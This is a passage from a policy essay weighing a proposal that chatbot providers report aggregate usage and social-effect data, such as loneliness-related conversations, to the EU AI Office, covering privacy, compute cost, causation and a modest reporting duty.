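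The most serious objection to monitoring social effects is privacy. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts, and an authority that read those conversations would do more damage than most of the problems it was looking for. Reporting only totals would be less intrusive. A provider could use software to sort a random sample of conversations, report, for example, that 2% of European conversations concerned loneliness, and withhold any category small enough to identify someone. Providers that keep no logs would still have to start keeping some, at least briefly, which would reduce their users' privacy.

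The computing would cost very little. CCDH needed only 20,000 images. If a provider sorted 20,000 conversations of 2,000 tokens each with a model the size of Kimi K2.5, it would use:

2 × (32 × 10^9) × (20,000 × 2,000) ≈ 2.6 × 10^18 FLOP

That is less than a millionth of the estimated compute for training Kimi K2.5. Rare harms would require larger samples, since a problem that occurs in one conversation out of 1,000 would turn up only about 20 times. Most of the money would go on staff to design the categories and check the results. A company with millions of users could afford this, but it would be a poor use of a start-up's money. The AI Office's small evaluation unit would also have to find time to read the reports.

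More data alone will not remove the objection that causation is unclear. If lonely people turn to chatbots, a survey will find that heavy users are lonely, whether or not the chatbot made them so. Researchers can get better evidence when a provider introduces a feature in one country before another, or switches one off, because they can compare people before and after the change. This requires the dates of the change and figures from both periods, which is a reason to collect usage data early, but not to fine anyone on the basis of a trend.

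A modest reporting duty would accommodate these objections. Providers of the most widely used models would regularly send the AI Office total usage figures by country and broad purpose, with the dates of major changes, and vetted researchers could work with the data. The Commission could encourage this through a revised Code, but companies that have not signed the Code, such as Meta, would probably supply the data only if lawmakers amended the Act.
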